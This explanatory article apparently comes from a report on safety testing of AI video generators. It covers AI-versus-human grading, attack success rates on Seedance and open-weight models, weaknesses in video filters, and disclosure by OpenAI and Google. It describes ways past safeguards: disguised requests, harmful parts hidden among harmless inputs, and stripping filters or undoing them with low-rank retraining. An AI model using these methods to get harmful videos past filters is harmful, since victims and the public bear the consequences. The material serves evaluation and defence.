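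Human graders are slow and expensive, and the work exposes them to disturbing videos, so most benchmarks use an AI model to grade the outputs. Miao and colleagues found that the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's was above 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement) in eight of the 12 categories, but only 0.60 for disturbing content. In that category, people judged 98% of Pika's videos unsafe, while GPT-4 judged 73% unsafe, perhaps because it missed scenes that were frightening but not bloody.

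GPT-4o agreed with people on 86% of videos in Potter and colleagues' test, so a small gap between models, such as 33% against 36%, is weak evidence of a real difference. Ma and colleagues relied on earlier research to justify using GPT-4o.

Sound seems to make automatic grading harder. Jiang and colleagues first tried three AI judges, which all agreed on only 62% of the videos and sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. The researchers then had three trained experts judge all 32,592 videos. The experts all agreed on 96%, so people could apply the definition of harm more consistently than the AI judges did.

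### A commercial service tested with sound

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark is also the closest to a 2026 audit of a leading video service. Of the four generators it covered, only ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was a closed service with commercial safeguards. Seedance produced the intended harm for 34% of requests. The rates for the three models with published weights were 73% (MiniMax-H3), 79% (daVinci-MagiHuman) and 92% (LTX-2), although two of these models couldn't handle every kind of request.

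Jiang and colleagues count a refusal as a success for the safeguards, so the 34% reflects both how often Seedance refuses and how often the videos it returns are harmful. If the three open models returned a video for every request, the totals imply that Seedance returned about 6,700 videos and refused about 4,300 requests, or 39%. About 56% of the videos it returned would then have been harmful. Much of the protection came from ByteDance's refusals, and the checks on what got through look weaker than the 34% suggests.

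Requests to Seedance succeeded 45% of the time when they included text and 17% of the time when they consisted only of pictures, sound or video. ByteDance may have filtered pictures, sound and video more strictly than text, or Seedance may have been worse at interpreting requests without text.

The open models produced harmful output less often when a request was disguised, presumably because they were less likely to interpret it correctly. Disguise had the opposite effect on Seedance, which produced harmful output for 31% of direct requests and between 35% and 45% of the three disguised types. Seedance probably misinterpreted some disguised requests too, but the disguise helped more requests get past the filters.

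#### Other people's filters

Outsiders used the same benchmark to test two video filters that had done well in their developers' own experiments. GuardReasoner-Omni, from Zhu and colleagues, caught 71.5% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 24% of 550 harmless ones. SafeWatch caught only 9.7%, but it can examine only video, and many of the requests contained no video.

These filters performed worst when harmful material was surrounded by harmless material. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 88% of requests when all four inputs were openly harmful, but 56% when only one of the four was harmful. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in filters that checked only the text or only the picture. Those filters failed about 80% of the time in seven of ten categories.

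Jiang and colleagues trained a filter, PerceptGuard, to compare the risk of a whole request with the risk of each part. When the parts are harmless alone but harmful together, the training penalizes the filter unless it gives the whole a risk score at least 0.2 higher than that of the riskiest part. PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless ones. This is a clear improvement, but they tested it on their own benchmark, as Zhu and colleagues had done with theirs.

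### When anyone can download the model

None of the open generators in Potter and colleagues' test refused any requests. Refusing usually requires a separate program, which a developer can publish with the model but can't make anyone run.

| Measure | What someone running a downloaded model must do to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Prompt filter or rewriting | Leave it out |
| Output classifier | Leave it out |
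| Watermark or C2PA record added afterwards | Leave it out |
| Steering during generation | Leave it out |
| Concept erasure in the weights | Retrain the model |
| Filtering of the training data | Retrain the model with the missing material |
| Withheld component, such as Kyutai's voice encoder | Build a replacement |

Retraining sounds like a serious obstacle, but it no longer requires changing the whole model. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. If *W* is one of these grids, the adapted model uses

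W_new = W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* is a short, wide one. Multiplying them gives a grid the same size as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the two contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. People can share the result as a small file, and others can add it to their own copy of the model.

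So few numbers can be enough because the model can already produce most of the features required. A generator trained without a certain cartoon character can still draw cats, cartoons and glasses, so it only has to learn to combine them in a new way. That would explain why brief retraining undid most of the effect of filtering in Creţu and colleagues' experiments.

To train a model on pictures of real victims, offenders generally need one whose weights they can change. Some nudifier sites also use models with published weights. But the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos doesn't show how many were made with such models, so it's unclear how much the total would fall if commercial services had better safeguards.

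Hosting sites can refuse to carry a model or an add-on, as Thiel's group asked them to do with an older version of Stable Diffusion. Removal makes a model harder to find, which may deter people who aren't technically skilled or very determined, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have, as Microsoft discovered with VibeVoice.

Published weights do help safety in one way, by letting outsiders examine the model. The experiments on erasing concepts from video generators used models like HunyuanVideo and Wan2.1 because researchers could alter them and measure the result, which nobody outside Google can do with Veo.

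### What the companies disclose

Readers therefore depend on what the developers of closed models choose to publish. OpenAI's report on Sora 2 gave two error rates for each of six categories. Google has published less for its more recent models. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) says the company's safety tests found no regression from Veo 3.1 but gives no figure. Google's report on Veo 3 didn't give violation rates either, so readers have no baseline for judging that claim.

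On the same page, Google is much more precise about video quality, giving both test results and sample sizes. In a comparison with Veo 3.1 Fast, the new model had a win rate of 54.6% across 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% across 646 prompts with a starting image.

For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind lists automated and human evaluations, test attacks by specialist teams and software, and ethics reviews before release. It promised to publish results for capabilities such as video editing once outside developers got access, but made no similar promise for safety results.

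| | Sora 2 (September 2025) | Veo 3.1 Lite (April 2026) | Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safety prompts | "Thousands" | Not given | Not given |
| Share of harmful videos blocked | 95.1% to 99.7%, by category | Not given | Not given |
| Share of harmless videos let through | 94.6% to 99.1%, by category | Not given | Not given |
| Safety compared with an earlier model | Not given | "No regression" | Not given |
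| Quality results | Not given | Yes, with sample sizes | Promised for later |

Published figures give outsiders something to check, though whether a company publishes them doesn't establish how good its safeguards are. Because OpenAI listed its categories, readers can see that false news wasn't among them, and NewsGuard's test shows why the omission mattered.

Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since knowing exactly what a filter looks for would help people get around it. Publishing an overall error rate would give away very little, because someone who knows that a filter misses 5% of violent videos, for example, still can't tell which ones it misses.
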